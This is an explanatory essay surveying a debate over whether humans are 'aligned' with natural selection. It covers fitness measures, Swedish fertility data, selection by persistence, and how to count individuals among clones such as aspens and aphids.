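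Goodman and colleagues also estimated each person's long-term fitness. For every living descendant, they calculated how many more children that descendant could expect to have, then multiplied by relatedness, which is one-half for a child, one-quarter for a grandchild and so on. A grandchild who can expect 1.6 more children therefore adds 0.4 to the person's score. The score rose almost in a straight line with the number of children a person had and did not level off even for the largest families. The best family size for long-term fitness was far above the group's average of 1.7 children.

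The correlation between number of children and long-term fitness was 0.84. Some of this follows from the method, because a person with more children usually has more descendants to add up. The linear relationship is better evidence against a serious trade-off between the number of children and their later success, since such a trade-off would have made the line curve.

The study also found that poorer families had more great-great-grandchildren by 2009, mainly because each generation started having children earlier. Goodman and colleagues point out that starting earlier gives no lasting advantage if every generation is below replacement, since faster turnover may only end the family line sooner.

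Several things limit the conclusion. Couples with six children may have been healthier than couples with two, or keener on children, so the results cannot show what would have happened if a particular couple had had one more. The participants also came from one part of one country with a strong welfare state. And the score includes only direct descendants, whereas inclusive fitness also includes any extra nieces and nephews who existed because of a childless woman's help. She would need to add two of them to make up for each child she could have had, which would be difficult in a society where nearly every child survives anyway.

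*The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I* notes that behavioural ecologists have generally assumed that people in industrial societies do not maximise fitness, because so many have few children or none. The Swedish study supports that assumption better than birth rates alone do, because it tested for a delayed benefit that could have made small families worthwhile and found none.

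### Whether selection is now raising fertility

If some people want more children than others, and their children inherit that desire, it should spread. Several commenters on Cannell's essay expect natural selection to correct low fertility in this way.

Suppose a tenth of a population has 3 children per couple and the rest have 1.5. The two groups never intermarry, everyone survives, and children have families as large as their parents' were. The group with large families grows to 18% of the population after one generation, 31% after two and 47% after three. The total population falls by 28% over the three generations and then starts to rise.

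Real children copy their parents much less closely, which slows the process. They may also be copying a religion or a way of life, which they can abandon. In the Swedish study, people who had any children averaged 2.3, while their own parents had averaged 3.2. Natural selection is too slow to be the main cause of a drop that large within one generation, and culture could presumably also raise family sizes faster than selection could.

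Goodman and colleagues report that studies of both traditional and modern populations consistently find selection for having a first child earlier. They had no genetic data, which they say would be necessary to find out whether this selection is changing the population.

Selection also requires differences in family size, so it has less to act on when nearly everyone has about two children. *Grandmother effects over the Finnish demographic transition* reports that these differences increased greatly among Finnish women as fertility declined. Relative to the average, though, they rose and then fell. The standard deviation of family size was 57% of the average in the 1870s, 74% in the 1900s, and 52% by the 1970s, when the average family had 2.15 children.

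*Current global status of male reproductive health* suggests that genes for poor fertility may now persist more easily, because selection for high fertility has weakened and assisted conception helps people who would otherwise have remained childless. Selection could still strengthen the desire for children while the physical ability to conceive declined, since these are different traits.

### Why evolved creatures do not calculate fitness

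*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares hypotheses, one of which is that natural selection never shaped human minds to choose the best family size. It did not have to, because before modern contraception, people who wanted sex and cared for the resulting children had descendants without thinking about how many children to have.

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides called creatures like this adaptation-executers, a term that Yudkowsky borrowed for his essay. Adaptation-executers act on dispositions that raised fitness in the past, even after their effect on fitness has changed. A hen will raise ducklings if someone replaces her eggs with a duck's, because she is disposed to sit on the eggs in her nest and look after whatever hatches. In nature, those are almost always her own chicks.

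A brain that tried to calculate fitness directly would have to predict how a meal affects the number of one's great-grandchildren. That depends on future weather, rivals, illnesses and mates, and Cannell stresses how little computation a brain can do on about 20 watts of power. The brain would also get the results too late to learn from them. Hunger fades within minutes of eating, but an animal usually dies before the number of its great-grandchildren can be known.

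Biologists nevertheless found it useful to model animals as if they were maximising fitness. In the late 1980s Cosmides and Tooby rejected this as a description of how minds work. They proposed that the mind contains many specialised mechanisms for things like food, mates and kin, each of which tracks something that used to correlate with fitness.

### Three offers that a fitness maximiser would accept

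Soares uses several thought experiments to support his claim that people do not pursue fitness.

In one thought experiment, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and art with a mechanism that does everything this enjoyment evolved to do, such as making you settle in safe places with plenty of food, but does it better. If you worry that partners would find you less attractive without a love of art, the offer includes exactly enough extra attractiveness to compensate. Someone who cared only about fitness would accept. Soares would refuse, and he asks readers whether their own objections have anything to do with the number of their descendants.

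Most parents love their children, but Soares doubts that they care whether those children have genomes. He asks whether parents would protest that almost everything of value was being destroyed if their children were going to exchange their biological bodies for silicon ones. People disagree about whether such children should count toward inclusive fitness, but Soares argues that the parents' love would not depend on the answer.

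Soares's most extreme offer is to kill you immediately and use your atoms to build something that spreads your genes as effectively as those atoms could. By the standard of fitness, this is about the best offer anyone could receive, yet Soares expects most people to find it abhorrent. Fear of death does not seem to explain that reaction, because Soares says he would eagerly die to be replaced by something that pursued, equally well, what he would value on full reflection. However, he would expect that replacement to bring him back before long, so the two offers are not perfectly matched.

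These examples appeal to readers' own reactions, and Soares presents no survey. They also have to be strange, because in ordinary life enjoying beauty, loving children and wanting to stay alive rarely conflict so sharply with having descendants. Soares accepts that no small change to human psychology would greatly increase fitness, since evolution would probably have made it already. He claims only that people do not pursue these things for the sake of fitness.

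### Breeding people who care about fitness

The AI alignment researcher Peter Barnett asks how hard it would be to produce people who did care about fitness. He imagines a god that wants people as intelligent as we are who value inclusive genetic fitness above all, for its own sake. The god has unlimited power but understands no more than present-day humans do. It can kill people, clone them and reorganise their societies, but it does not know which changes to their genes or brains would give them a particular goal. Barnett says he is not recommending any of the methods he discusses.

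The god could punish people for pursuing substitutes for fitness, for example by making anyone who uses a condom permanently infertile. Contraception already carries a genetic penalty, because people who use it have fewer children. Increasing the penalty might eventually make people dislike contraception, but they could dislike it without valuing fitness.

The god could rely on culture instead. Adults would teach children to work out how many genes they share with each person they know and to care about people in that proportion. Some children might come to value fitness sincerely, while others would conform to win approval. Moving them to a society that despised fitness might reveal which were sincere. Even the sincere believers could not reliably pass their values on, and such beliefs drift over generations, as religions do.

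A harsher proposal is for the god to breed an instinct into people. Before people have sex, the god asks them whether it will produce a child, then clones some of those who answer correctly and kills some of those who answer wrongly. After many generations, people might sense the answer. The god could then select for people who have sex only when it will lead to a child. Barnett thinks they would come to value reproductive sex but still not care about fitness itself, which also includes helping relatives.

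His final proposal is to select for people who easily learn the concept of fitness and then come to care about it. He compares this to sexual attraction. Babies do not understand gender, but children learn the concept and most later feel attracted to a particular gender. If knowing and caring about fitness were extremely attractive to potential partners for tens or thousands of generations, a similar disposition might evolve. But people might also learn to act as if they cared, because doing so brought them status and sex.

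Barnett's predictions about what each method would produce are informed guesses that no experiment supports. His standard is also very demanding, because a person who valued fitness alongside friendship and music would fail it. But his proposals show one reason why selection might not produce the goal even if the goal would be useful. Selection acts on behaviour and its results, and many different motives can lead to the same behaviour.

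### Sperm donation and other missed opportunities

Sperm donation is a more realistic test. A donor can have many genetic children with little effort and without raising any of them. If men wanted above all to spread their genes, they would compete fiercely to donate, and one commenter on Cannell's essay imagines them paying their life savings to do it. TekhneMakre observes that few men are very interested in donating. Egg donation gives women a similar opportunity, although it is much more demanding.

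The test shows how little most men want the chance to donate sperm, even though there would not be enough places for all of them to father dozens of children that way. Hamilton's method would give some of the credit for a donor's children to the people who raise them, but an allele that made men donate would still spread.

TekhneMakre adds that very many people have sex while taking care to avoid pregnancy, even though they could raise a child. He also says he is revolted by the thought of a humanity made up entirely of copies of himself, although someone who cared only about spreading his genes would consider it ideal.

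### Replies in favour of human motives

Cannell thinks this case sets an absurd standard. Nobody could have pursued inclusive fitness by name before Hamilton defined it, but people wanted descendants long before that. He points to the biblical command to "be fruitful and multiply", to aristocrats' concern with bloodlines, and to an imagined Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin. Cannell thinks such a man was pursuing fitness as explicitly as anyone could at the time.

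This is a good reply to the claim that human motives have nothing to do with reproduction. But wanting one's family to prosper is different from wanting as many descendants as possible. In the Swedish families, parents who had fewer children gave them a better start in life but ended up with fewer descendants.

Cannell also gives examples of people who deliberately pursue genetic offspring. Some men go to great lengths to donate sperm for little or no money, and some have broken the law to do it. TekhneMakre accepts most of these men as genuine examples, along with women who freely choose to have a dozen children, but thinks there are very few such people. Cannell and TekhneMakre disagree about Elon Musk, whom Cannell describes as heading for high fitness without consciously seeking it. TekhneMakre replies that Musk could have far more children by donating sperm. Cannell predicts that the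 genes of deliberate reproducers will spread if people's other motives for having children ever fail too often, but he offers no genetic evidence for this.

His last reply is that an explicit fitness goal would probably have been a bad design. A brain that had to work out how every meal would affect future generations would be slow and often wrong, whereas hunger works well and takes little effort. Evolution therefore gave people many overlapping drives, so that if one fails in some people, others may still lead them to have children. He accuses Soares of criticising a detail while ignoring how well the whole design performs.

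The reply explains why people do not constantly calculate their fitness, but not why they do not want to maximize it. A chess player relies on rules of thumb because nobody can calculate every line, but drops a rule on seeing that it loses the game. A person who cared about fitness could rely on hunger and lust in the same way. That person would give up contraception or start donating sperm after learning how these affect the number of descendants, but most people who learn this do neither.

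The two sides agree on more by the end of the dialogue than at the start. Cannell says the claim that humans do not mentally optimise for fitness is true but uninteresting if "humans" means individuals. TekhneMakre decides that "misaligned with evolution" was a poor description, because evolution has no goals for the future that anyone could go against. He proposes the term "selection-misalignment" for cases in which a process selects strongly for one thing and produces an agent that pursues another.

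### The verdict on each measure

| Measure | Verdict on humans | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of living members | Success so far | 8.3 billion people, more than 10,000 times a typical great ape species |
| Replacement of each generation | Borderline, and getting worse | Between 2.19 and 2.25 births per woman, with replacement at about 2.1 to 2.2 |
| Share of the human gene pool | No verdict on humans as a whole | Some people and alleles gain only what others lose |
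| Direct descendants, compared with what was possible | Most people in rich countries probably fall well short | Goodman and colleagues found no family size at which the benefit of more children levelled off |
| Inclusive fitness, compared with what was possible | Probably also well short, but unmeasured | Two extra nieces or nephews would be needed to offset one child forgone |
| Wanting children and caring for kin | Widespread, though it varies | Parental love and the long history of concern with bloodlines |
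| Wanting fitness for its own sake | Very rare | Contraception, little interest in sperm donation, and likely reactions to Soares's offers |

The gene-pool row has no overall verdict because the shares of a gene pool always add up to 100%. TekhneMakre's measure can show that a childless couple did badly compared with their neighbours, but not that humanity as a whole did badly. When he says that humans fail on this measure, he means that most individuals pass up chances to increase their own share. If everyone took those chances equally, there would be more people but the shares would stay the same.

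## Testing the claim that evolution rewards only what maintains itself

Cannell, TekhneMakre and Soares all judge humans by their genes, their offspring or their numbers. Grace thinks natural selection, in its broadest sense, instead favours whatever tends to exist, so people who have few children may still belong to something that does extremely well. If she is right, low birth rates are poor evidence that humans have stopped doing what selection favoured.

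### Two versions of the claim

Grace begins with the usual accusation that people who cared about spreading their genes would not spend modern wealth on dogs and sitting rooms, but would use it to raise fifty children per family. She agrees that people do not behave like this, but replies that selection works on more than genes. Something may be common because it comes into existence easily, lasts, or makes many copies of itself while it lasts, and Grace counts all of these as natural selection. Her examples include memorable ideas, tools that are easy to think of and copy, and rocks at the bottoms of mountains. She grants that her use of the term may not match the dictionary definition.

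By this standard, Grace thinks humanity may be doing astonishingly well. Although human urges evolved for life 200,000 years ago, humanity could plausibly spread to other stars and galaxies, which very few kinds of thing could do. She also sees a large chance that people will destroy themselves first, and she does not think they pursue survival as hard as they could.

A short essay posted online in 2022 makes a similar claim about physical processes. It defines a process as any structured physical or chemical reaction that consumes fuel, and calls a process defensible to the extent that it maintains itself against interference. In this account, evolution favours whatever is most defensible per unit of fuel. Having offspring and staying alive are both ways to maintain a process, but staying alive preserves a person's structure much more accurately. The essay concludes that long life need not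 defy evolution, and that contraception need not either, because it lets people guide their own reproduction. It also cites the human desire to remember as evidence, because remembering keeps a pattern of thought going.

Both versions treat reproduction as one form of persistence. Giving survival and copying separate numbers shows how far that is true.

### Survival plus copies

Suppose that each member of some type has a probability s of surviving the year, and leaves an average of c copies that are alive at the year's end. Copies that die sooner do not count. A commenter under Grace's post makes the same point, that producing more of yourself helps only if the copies then survive. If the population starts with N₀ members, its size after t years is

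N = N₀ × (s + c)ᵗ

The table follows several invented types for a century, starting with 100 members of each.

| Type | Survival (s) | Copies (c) | Growth per year | Number after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Durable, no copies | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 | about 37 |
| Lives one year, copies well | 0 | 1.05 | 1.05 | about 13,000 |
| Lives one year, copies badly | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | fewer than 1 |
| Durable, few copies | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.01 | about 270 |
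| Fragile, more copies | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.01 | about 270 |

Durable objects that make no copies last 100 years on average, while copiers last at most a year but leave an average of 1.05 copies each. The copiers end up more than 300 times as numerous. If they leave an average of only 0.95 copies each, the durable objects end up more numerous. Neither durability nor copying always wins, because the outcome depends on the sum of the two.

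A large head start does not keep the durable type ahead either. If a million durable objects start alongside a single good copier, the copier's descendants catch up after about 235 years, when there are roughly 94,000 of each. Something like this may have happened at the origin of life. Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, suggest that rare, unstable chemical structures that could copy themselves may have spread quickly and displaced more stable ones that could not. They find it equally plausible that stable structures accumulated first, because unstable ones fell apart sooner, and that copying later emerged from them.

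Grace's rocks neither copy themselves nor last forever, so modeling them requires one more term, the rate at which new rocks arrive. If ten new rocks fall from a mountain each year and each rock at the bottom has a 99% chance of lasting another year, the pile grows until it loses as many rocks as it gains, which happens at 10 / 0.01 = 1,000 rocks. Doubling either the rocks' average lifetime or the rate at which they fall doubles the pile. Copying, by contrast, produces growth that continues until some resource runs out, because each new copy can make further copies.

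A post titled *evolution is probably not what you think it is* likewise explains that things are common because they seldom break or are easy to make, and calls this pure statistics. It compares populations that grow by factors of 1, 1.001 and 1.0011 per step. The first stays the same size, while the second doubles about every 693 steps. The third population's size relative to the second doubles about every 6,900 steps. This happens without any of the populations needing growth as a goal.

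The 2022 essay measures defensibility per unit of fuel, which leads to the same sum. Using less fuel may help a creature survive a shortage or feed more young, which would raise s or c. If the saving changes neither, it doesn't affect which type becomes common.

### Tokens and types

Whether the persistence claim is true depends on whether it is about tokens or types. A token is one particular thing, and a type is a pattern that many tokens can share. For example, the word "noon" contains four letters if we count tokens but two, n and o, if we count types.

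If the claim is that selection favours individual things that last, the good copiers are counterexamples, and so are Pacific salmon, which swim upstream, spawn once and die. Suppose a salmon leaves an average of one offspring that survives to spawn. A variant that held back some energy might have a 10% chance of surviving to spawn again but leave 20% fewer offspring. Ignoring how long the young take to mature, each variant salmon is replaced by an average of 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 spawners, counting itself if it survives, so the variant declines even though its members live longer.

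The last two rows of the table show the same thing for two types that both grow by 1% a year, so selection favours neither. After a century, about 37 of the original durable tokens still exist, but none of the original fragile ones do. If selection rewarded lasting tokens, it would have favoured the durable type.

If the claim is about types, it comes close to repeating the definition of fitness. A type lasts as long as it has tokens, and the number of tokens grows by a factor of s + c, which is absolute fitness with survival included. So saying that selection favours types that maintain themselves in large numbers adds little to saying that it favours fitter types.

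The two statements still differ if "keeps existing" only means not dying out. A type that exactly replaces itself lasts as long as one that grows by 5% a year, provided there is room for both. Once food or space runs out, the faster-growing type takes an increasing share and may eliminate the other. Selection therefore favors one type over the other even though each would have lasted indefinitely alone.

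Sterile worker ants are harder to fit into the model, because workers make no copies of themselves yet appear in every generation. The alleles that produce workers are passed on by the relatives that workers help, so whether those alleles spread depends on Hamilton's rule, not on a worker's own s and c. Thomas and colleagues accept that inclusive fitness and group selection explain sterile workers, but they think a focus on persistence can still draw attention to how a colony keeps its division of labour as individual workers die and are replaced.

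The same model only partly supports the 2022 essay on human longevity. A person who never died and had no children would have a growth factor of 1. That is lower than the factor for a family that grows by even 1% a generation, but higher than the factor for a population with Thailand's current birth rate, where each generation would be 41% as large as the last. People who stopped ageing would still die in accidents. If accidents killed one in 1,000 of them each year, about 37% would be alive after 1,000 years.

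Contraception would help a lineage only if smaller families led to more descendants in later generations, and Goodman and colleagues did not find this in Sweden. People could use control over their reproduction to leave more descendants, but most people who use contraception do not use it for that purpose.

### Persistence in evolutionary biology

Some biologists and philosophers take selection by persistence seriously for reasons unrelated to human birth rates. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) traces the idea to work that the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard published from 2004 onwards. Bouchard wanted to explain organisms that adapt without clearly reproducing. One is Pando, a quaking aspen grove of about 40 hectares whose trunks all grow from one root system. Such plants can live for thousands or tens of thousands of years, so counting their offspring misses much of what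 happens to them.

Ford Doolittle and Andrew Inkpen extended the idea in 2018 under the slogan "It's the song, not the singer". They argue that a pattern can persist while different things carry it out, as a song survives its singers. The modern nitrogen cycle, in which living things move nitrogen between the air, the soil and one another, has lasted about 2.7 billion years, although the species that perform each step have changed greatly. Their claim is about types, so it does not require any particular organism or species to last.

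Wong and colleagues went further in 2023 with a principle they call selection for function, which they apply even to minerals and stars. They describe systems whose parts can combine in many ways. New combinations keep forming, and the ones that help the system persist accumulate. They suggested that Darwinian selection might be a special case of this principle, which is close to Grace's view.

Thomas and colleagues use the idea more cautiously. They leave open whether Darwinian selection is a special case of it, and prefer to treat it as another way of describing evolution rather than a separate cause. They think it is most useful where reproduction and inheritance are weak or hard to define, such as in early chemistry, tumours and communities of microbes. They expect Darwinian selection to overtake it quickly once reliable copying exists. They also note that Michael Lynch and Johannes Jaeger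 have questioned how general and useful the idea is in biology.

Seed dormancy, one of their examples, shows why persistence can still matter in a species that reproduces. Suppose good and bad years alternate. A seed that sprouts leaves 4 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, while a dormant seed has a 90% chance of surviving to the next year. If all of a plant's seeds sprout, its line ends in the first bad year. If half of them sprout each year, the number of seeds is multiplied by 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.45 in a good year and by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 in a bad one. Over both years the number grows by about 10%, or 5% a year.

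Sprouting at once gives the higher average in any single year, 2 seeds against 1.45, but it is the wrong strategy over several years. Keeping every seed dormant also fails, because the number of seeds would fall by 10% every year. Keeping some seeds dormant spreads here because it leaves more descendants over several years, which ordinary evolutionary theory already explains, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledge.

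A female that reproduces without males can avoid spending half her effort on sons, but asexual lineages tend to be short-lived. Thomas and colleagues attribute part of the benefit of sex to the new combinations of genes it produces, which help populations cope with parasites and remove harmful mutations. They describe this as a case where a less efficient way of reproducing makes the whole population more durable. It does not show that reproduction is irrelevant to selection, because the organisms in every lineage compared reproduce.

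### What persistence alone cannot build

Differences in durability can sort things without making any of them more complex. When granite weathers, for example, feldspar and mica dissolve while quartz crystals remain, and a beach forms. Arthur compares this to pouring beads through a stack of increasingly fine meshes. The finest mesh alone would give the same result as the whole stack. Nothing new appears at any stage, so later rounds of selection cannot improve on earlier ones.

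Building an eye requires what Arthur calls cumulative selection, in which small improvements add up. He illustrates this with a combination lock, adapting an example that Richard Dawkins published in 1986. The lock has 23 wheels, each with 26 letters, and the target is a 23-letter phrase. If someone spins all the wheels every second, finding the phrase takes about 26²³ attempts, or 10²⁵ years. If the wheels that show the right letter stay in place, it takes fewer than 100 attempts on average.

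That example makes the search easier by letting the letters fall into place in any order. In nature, each intermediate form has to work well enough to survive. Arthur compares this to changing HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time using only real words, for example through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. He also calculates the worst case, in which only one order is possible. Opening the lock then requires 576 attempts, which would still take less than ten minutes.

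Adding more searchers hardly helps if they cannot build on earlier successes. A billion people each making a billion random guesses could expect to find a phrase of only 12 letters. Arthur uses this to argue that Earth does not have a stable climate and working chemical cycles just because one of the galaxy's many planets was bound to be lucky. If such a system is complex enough, even a trillion planets provide too few random attempts.

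According to Arthur, cumulative selection requires that a thing's features vary at random, that some states last longer than others, and that the variation is slow enough to preserve earlier gains. Reproduction is only one way to meet these conditions. Pando, an aspen grove, meets them because new trunks sprout within 30 to 40 metres of old ones and last longer where the soil is good, so the grove becomes denser there. If trunks could sprout anywhere, the good soil would fill only by luck.

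This is an alternative to counting an organism's offspring, but it explains only Pando's shape and density. The leaves and roots that let the grove grow evolved in ancestors that reproduced. One could also count every new trunk as a copy of an old one, and the grove would then fit the model of survival plus copies. Arthur prefers to keep growth and reproduction separate and treat both as means of cumulative selection.

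Arthur disagrees with Thomas and colleagues about how to treat things that exist only once. He applies his conditions to the whole Earth, treating life and its surroundings as a single system whose states differ in how long they last. Thomas and colleagues restrict their framework to cases in which several configurations exist at the same time and can be compared, and they say it does not suit the biosphere. They and Arthur agree that durability must be combined with a continuing supply of new variants, and Thomas and colleagues say explicitly that differences in persistence cannot produce cumulative change without it.

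Grace says her generalised selection created us. In a very broad sense it may have, since people could not exist if their atoms or planet had fallen apart. But the human brain is far too intricate to have come from sorting durable things from fragile ones. Its design accumulated because organisms copied their genes with small changes and some variants left more copies than others. So we cannot infer what selection favoured in human brains from what makes rocks common.

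### No reward for total existence

A commenter under Grace's post objects that natural selection favours relative fitness and that no term in the Price equation rewards total existence. The hard winter in the wolf example and the harmful allele that shrank its species both support this. The commenter adds that relative fitness often keeps things in existence, but only up to a point.

Grace could reply that the equation tracks only how a population's composition changes from one generation to the next, whereas she is asking what exists after a long time. Lineages that died out are no longer here, however successful their genes were while the lineages were declining. That is correct, but it describes which lineages are left and does not show that selection within them favored their survival.

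The same commenter says the claim is group selection relabelled as "existence". This criticism applies to Grace's step from what selection favoured in individuals to how long humanity might last, because genes can spread while their species declines. It does not apply to her example of rocks at the bottom of a mountain, since rocks do not reproduce and their abundance can be explained without group selection.

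### A claim that fits almost anything

It is often unclear which type is supposed to persist. Grace says that humanity may last for a very long time, or that there may be "the prolonged existence of some important aspects of our being". A person's exact combination of genes usually disappears when that person dies. The human species may last much longer, mammals longer still, and life even longer. If we choose a broad enough type, we can describe almost any loss as continued existence.

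One commenter argues that if selection favours whatever keeps existing, almost any process might count as aligned with it, because the universe is expected eventually to reach an extremely long-lasting state in which little happens. Nobody would call that state a success for humanity, so a useful version of the claim has to specify in advance which pattern is supposed to persist.

The commenter also distinguishes humanity's alignment from that of individual people. Humanity as a whole probably fits the persistence claim for now, but this is nearly trivial because humanity is an evolving population. It would be more informative if most people wanted to create things that last. Many do, and they leave behind children, music, art and mausoleums. But it seems to the commenter that this is seldom their strongest desire and often serves another, such as a desire for status.

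Another commenter explains why humans might spread through the galaxy even if selection never gave them a special desire to exist. Survival and resources are useful for almost any aim, whether someone wants to paint, pray or raise a family. Writers on AI alignment call such intermediate aims instrumentally convergent. Grace finds it striking that urges from the distant past might lead to success on so large a scale. But if most ambitious creatures would seek survival and resources anyway, we can learn little from humanity's prospects about the particular objective for which it evolved.

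The 2022 essay says that contraception does not automatically depart from what evolution favours and that, to the extent it does, selection acts against it. This position has a different problem, which is that it is supported whether people who use contraception flourish or their lineages disappear. A testable claim would have to be more specific, for example that people who use contraception will have more living descendants after five generations than people who do not.

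Cannell's broadest version, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, raises the same problem. He describes the world as a collection of patterns that mutate and copy themselves at different rates. He defines an optimising process's objective as whatever function increases in the direction the process moves, and concludes that evolution's objective can only be "pattern measure", roughly how much of each pattern exists. But many quantities increase together as a process moves. As DNA became more abundant on Earth, so did cells, and so did genes in total, whatever they were made of. His definition does not determine which of these increases was the objective.

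A reader of Grace's post tries to defend the common idea that humans have overthrown natural selection. The reader distinguishes "natural selection", meaning the spread of genes, from "evolution", meaning the wider tendency of things to persist. Humans might then have escaped natural selection while remaining subject to evolution, perhaps by spreading ideas instead of DNA. This distinction makes the two positions compatible and shows that part of the disagreement is about which process to call evolution.

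### One history, many possible objectives

A commenter in the discussion of Cannell's essay explains the difficulty using reinforcement learning, in which a program changes its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. If evolution were such a program, we would have to infer its reward from the history of animal life. The reward might be the number of DNA molecules in the physical world. It might also include DNA in accurate simulations, or anything that works like DNA, whatever its chemistry. All these rewards would have given the same results so far, because animals have always used ordinary DNA. In another discussion, the same list also includes the future existence and spread of things in general.

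The candidates' scores differ only if people one day stop using DNA. The table shows their scores for several imagined futures, each with a vast number of the beings described.

| Possible objective | Humans so far | Simulated people with simulated DNA | People with a different genetic molecule | AI successors with human values but no genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical DNA | High | Zero | Zero | Zero |
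| Physical or accurately simulated DNA | High | High | Zero | Zero |
| DNA or anything that works like it | High | High | High | Zero |
| Whatever exists and spreads | High | High | High | High |

A commenter in a related discussion claims that evolution would favour a man building an AI successor over fathering 1,000 children, and fathering 1,000 children over fathering one. On this view, evolution would also favour replacing all of a person's genes with better ones, even if the person objected. These conclusions follow from the bottom row, which some people find obviously right. By the standard of physical DNA, however, the AI successor counts for nothing, and the person whose genes were replaced has lost what selection was supposed to promote.

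Cannell thinks it is clear that the information in DNA matters and the physical medium does not. He imagines computers that store human genetic information and run simulations in which it multiplies enormously. He admits that he is somewhat misaligned with the objective of spreading physical DNA alone, though not completely, since he is having children, and says he is increasingly aligned with more general objectives. Whether he counts as aligned with evolution therefore depends on which objective is used.

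Cannell's rule that only past observations count as evidence does not help us choose among the first three objectives, because they agree on everything that has happened so far. Another participant warns that if we define DNA broadly enough, almost any future will count as a success for evolution.

Many viruses have genes made of RNA, a molecule related to DNA, and they evolve by the same combination of mutation and unequal copying. Natural selection therefore does not require DNA. This gives some support to a general description of how selection works, but it does not settle what to call the objective in the case of humans, whose brains evolved through changes in DNA.

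If the bottom row refers to how many living things exist and for how long, it fits the past less well than the other three. The sex-ratio distorters described earlier can spread through a population of flies while causing it to collapse, and salmon that die after spawning can outcompete longer-lived ones. In such cases, selection reduces the total number of living things or shortens their lives. The row fits these cases only if "exists and spreads" means that a variant leaves more copies than its rivals, which is relative fitness again.

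## Counting fitness when patterns split or merge

Relative fitness compares how many copies different variants leave. To use it, we have to know what counts as one copy and which earlier copies it came from. This is easy for wolves, since a pup is a new wolf with two parents. It is harder for organisms that split into independent pieces or fuse with others into one body. Minds and AI models stored on computers could do both, so measuring their fitness requires rules for how to count splits and merges.

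### Growth or reproduction

A quaking aspen can spread by making seeds, which combine its genes with another tree's, or by sending up new stems from its roots. These stems carry the same genes as the original tree, apart from occasional mutations. Suppose one aspen spreads from its roots until it has 1,000 stems, while another leaves 20 seedlings and dies. The last row of the table follows an allele that each original tree carried in a single copy.

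| What we count | Aspen that spread from its roots | Aspen that left seedlings |
|---|---|---|
| Stems | 1,000 | 20 |
| Genetic individuals | 1 | 20 |
| Copies of the allele | 1,000 | 10 on average |

A genetic individual here means everything that grew from one seed. The aspen that spread from its roots has 50 times as many stems as its rival but only a twentieth as many genetic individuals. It has 100 times as many copies of its genes as its rival does, because each stem that grew from its roots carries all of its genes, while a seed receives only half of each parent's.

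The stem count predicts next year's seed production better if every stem produces about the same number of seeds. The number of genetic individuals matters more when a danger affects some genotypes and not others. Suppose a new disease kills every tree with a susceptible genotype, and each genotype has a one-half chance of being susceptible. The clone then has a one-half chance of losing all 1,000 stems. If the seedlings' chances were independent, all 20 would die only about one time in a million. Siblings share many genes, so the real risk would be higher, but still far lower than the clone's.

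In *What are dandelions and aphids?* (1977), the ecologist Daniel Janzen argued for counting genetic individuals even when their parts are not physically attached. Many dandelions make seeds without fertilisation, and the seedlings are genetically identical to the parent plant. Janzen treated all the dandelions that come from one sexually produced seed as a single individual, like a tree with no trunk whose parts are scattered across the fields. Aphids spend much of the year giving birth to daughters without mating, and he saw these births as the growth of one large animal. Richard Dawkins wrote in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) that, counted this way, as few as four individual dandelions might be competing for the whole of North America.

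Janzen's rule would also count human identical twins as one individual, and their parents as having had one child. That sounds wrong, but it isn't obvious why, since selection is affected by whether individuals differ genetically. If two plants are genetically identical, the survival of one instead of the other changes no allele's frequency.

### What makes something a new individual

Peter Godfrey-Smith offers a different test in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009). He rates things whose parts can reproduce, such as bodies made of cells, on three scales. The first is how narrow a bottleneck each new body passes through when it begins. The second is how far some parts specialise in reproduction while others, such as skin cells, give it up. The third is how integrated the whole is, meaning how much its parts depend on one another. Humans score highly on all three. A buffalo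 herd that splits in two scores very low, because many animals found each new herd, nearly all of them can breed, and each could survive for a while without the others.

The bottleneck matters because it lets selection act on differences between whole bodies. A human begins as one cell, so a mutation in that cell reaches every part of the body. An aspen stem grows from a group of root cells, so a mutation in one of them may end up in only part of the new stem.

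This test counts dandelion seeds and aphid daughters as offspring because each starts from a single cell. A new aspen stem is closer to growth. Janzen's rule counts all three as growth, so the two approaches differ only on dandelions and aphids.

Mutation is a reason to prefer Godfrey-Smith's test for aphids. Suppose one aphid has a mutation that protects it from an insecticide. After a farmer sprays the field, its daughters survive and the rest of the clone dies. This is ordinary natural selection, but we would miss it if we treated the clone as a single animal that had changed shape. Janzen could reply that the mutant had founded a new individual, but then he would need to say how much genetic difference that requires.

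There is no obvious amount of genetic difference at which one aspen tree becomes two. Suppose that each new stem acquires an average of 0.1 new mutations. Two lines of stems that separate will differ by about one mutation after each has gone through five rounds of sprouting, and by about 10 after 50 rounds. Most of these mutations will make no difference to survival, but a single one that does is enough for selection to begin favouring some stems over others.

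Arthur requires that features keep varying, so a set of perfect copies fails his condition no matter how many copies there are or how long they last. He also requires the variation to be slow enough to preserve earlier gains. A clone can therefore fail to adapt by copying itself either too accurately or too inaccurately.

### The relatedness of exact copies

Perfect copies also cause trouble for Hamilton's rule, because relatedness compares individuals with the population average. Suppose that a population consists only of one clone's 1,000 stems, and every stem has two copies of some allele. The actor's fraction, the recipient's fraction and the population average are all 1, so

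r = (1 − 1) / (1 − 1) = 0/0

which has no value. In the statistical definition, relatedness is the slope of a line through the data, and here all the data fall on a single point. Lines of any slope pass through it.

Exact copies have a relatedness of 1 if the population also contains other clones. If half of the trees in a forest belong to a clone with the allele and half to a clone without it, the allele's average frequency is 0.5, and r between two stems of the same clone is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1. The clone's family tree is the same with or without other clones, and only the surrounding population differs.

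If one stem in the 1,000 has a new mutation, its relatedness to the others at that gene is slightly negative, about −0.001, because only that stem has the new allele.

| Population | Gene | Relatedness between a stem and another in its clone |
|---|---|---|
| The clone alone | Identical in every stem | Undefined |
| Two clones in equal numbers | Different in the two clones | 1 |
| The clone alone | New mutation in one stem of 1,000 | About −0.001 |

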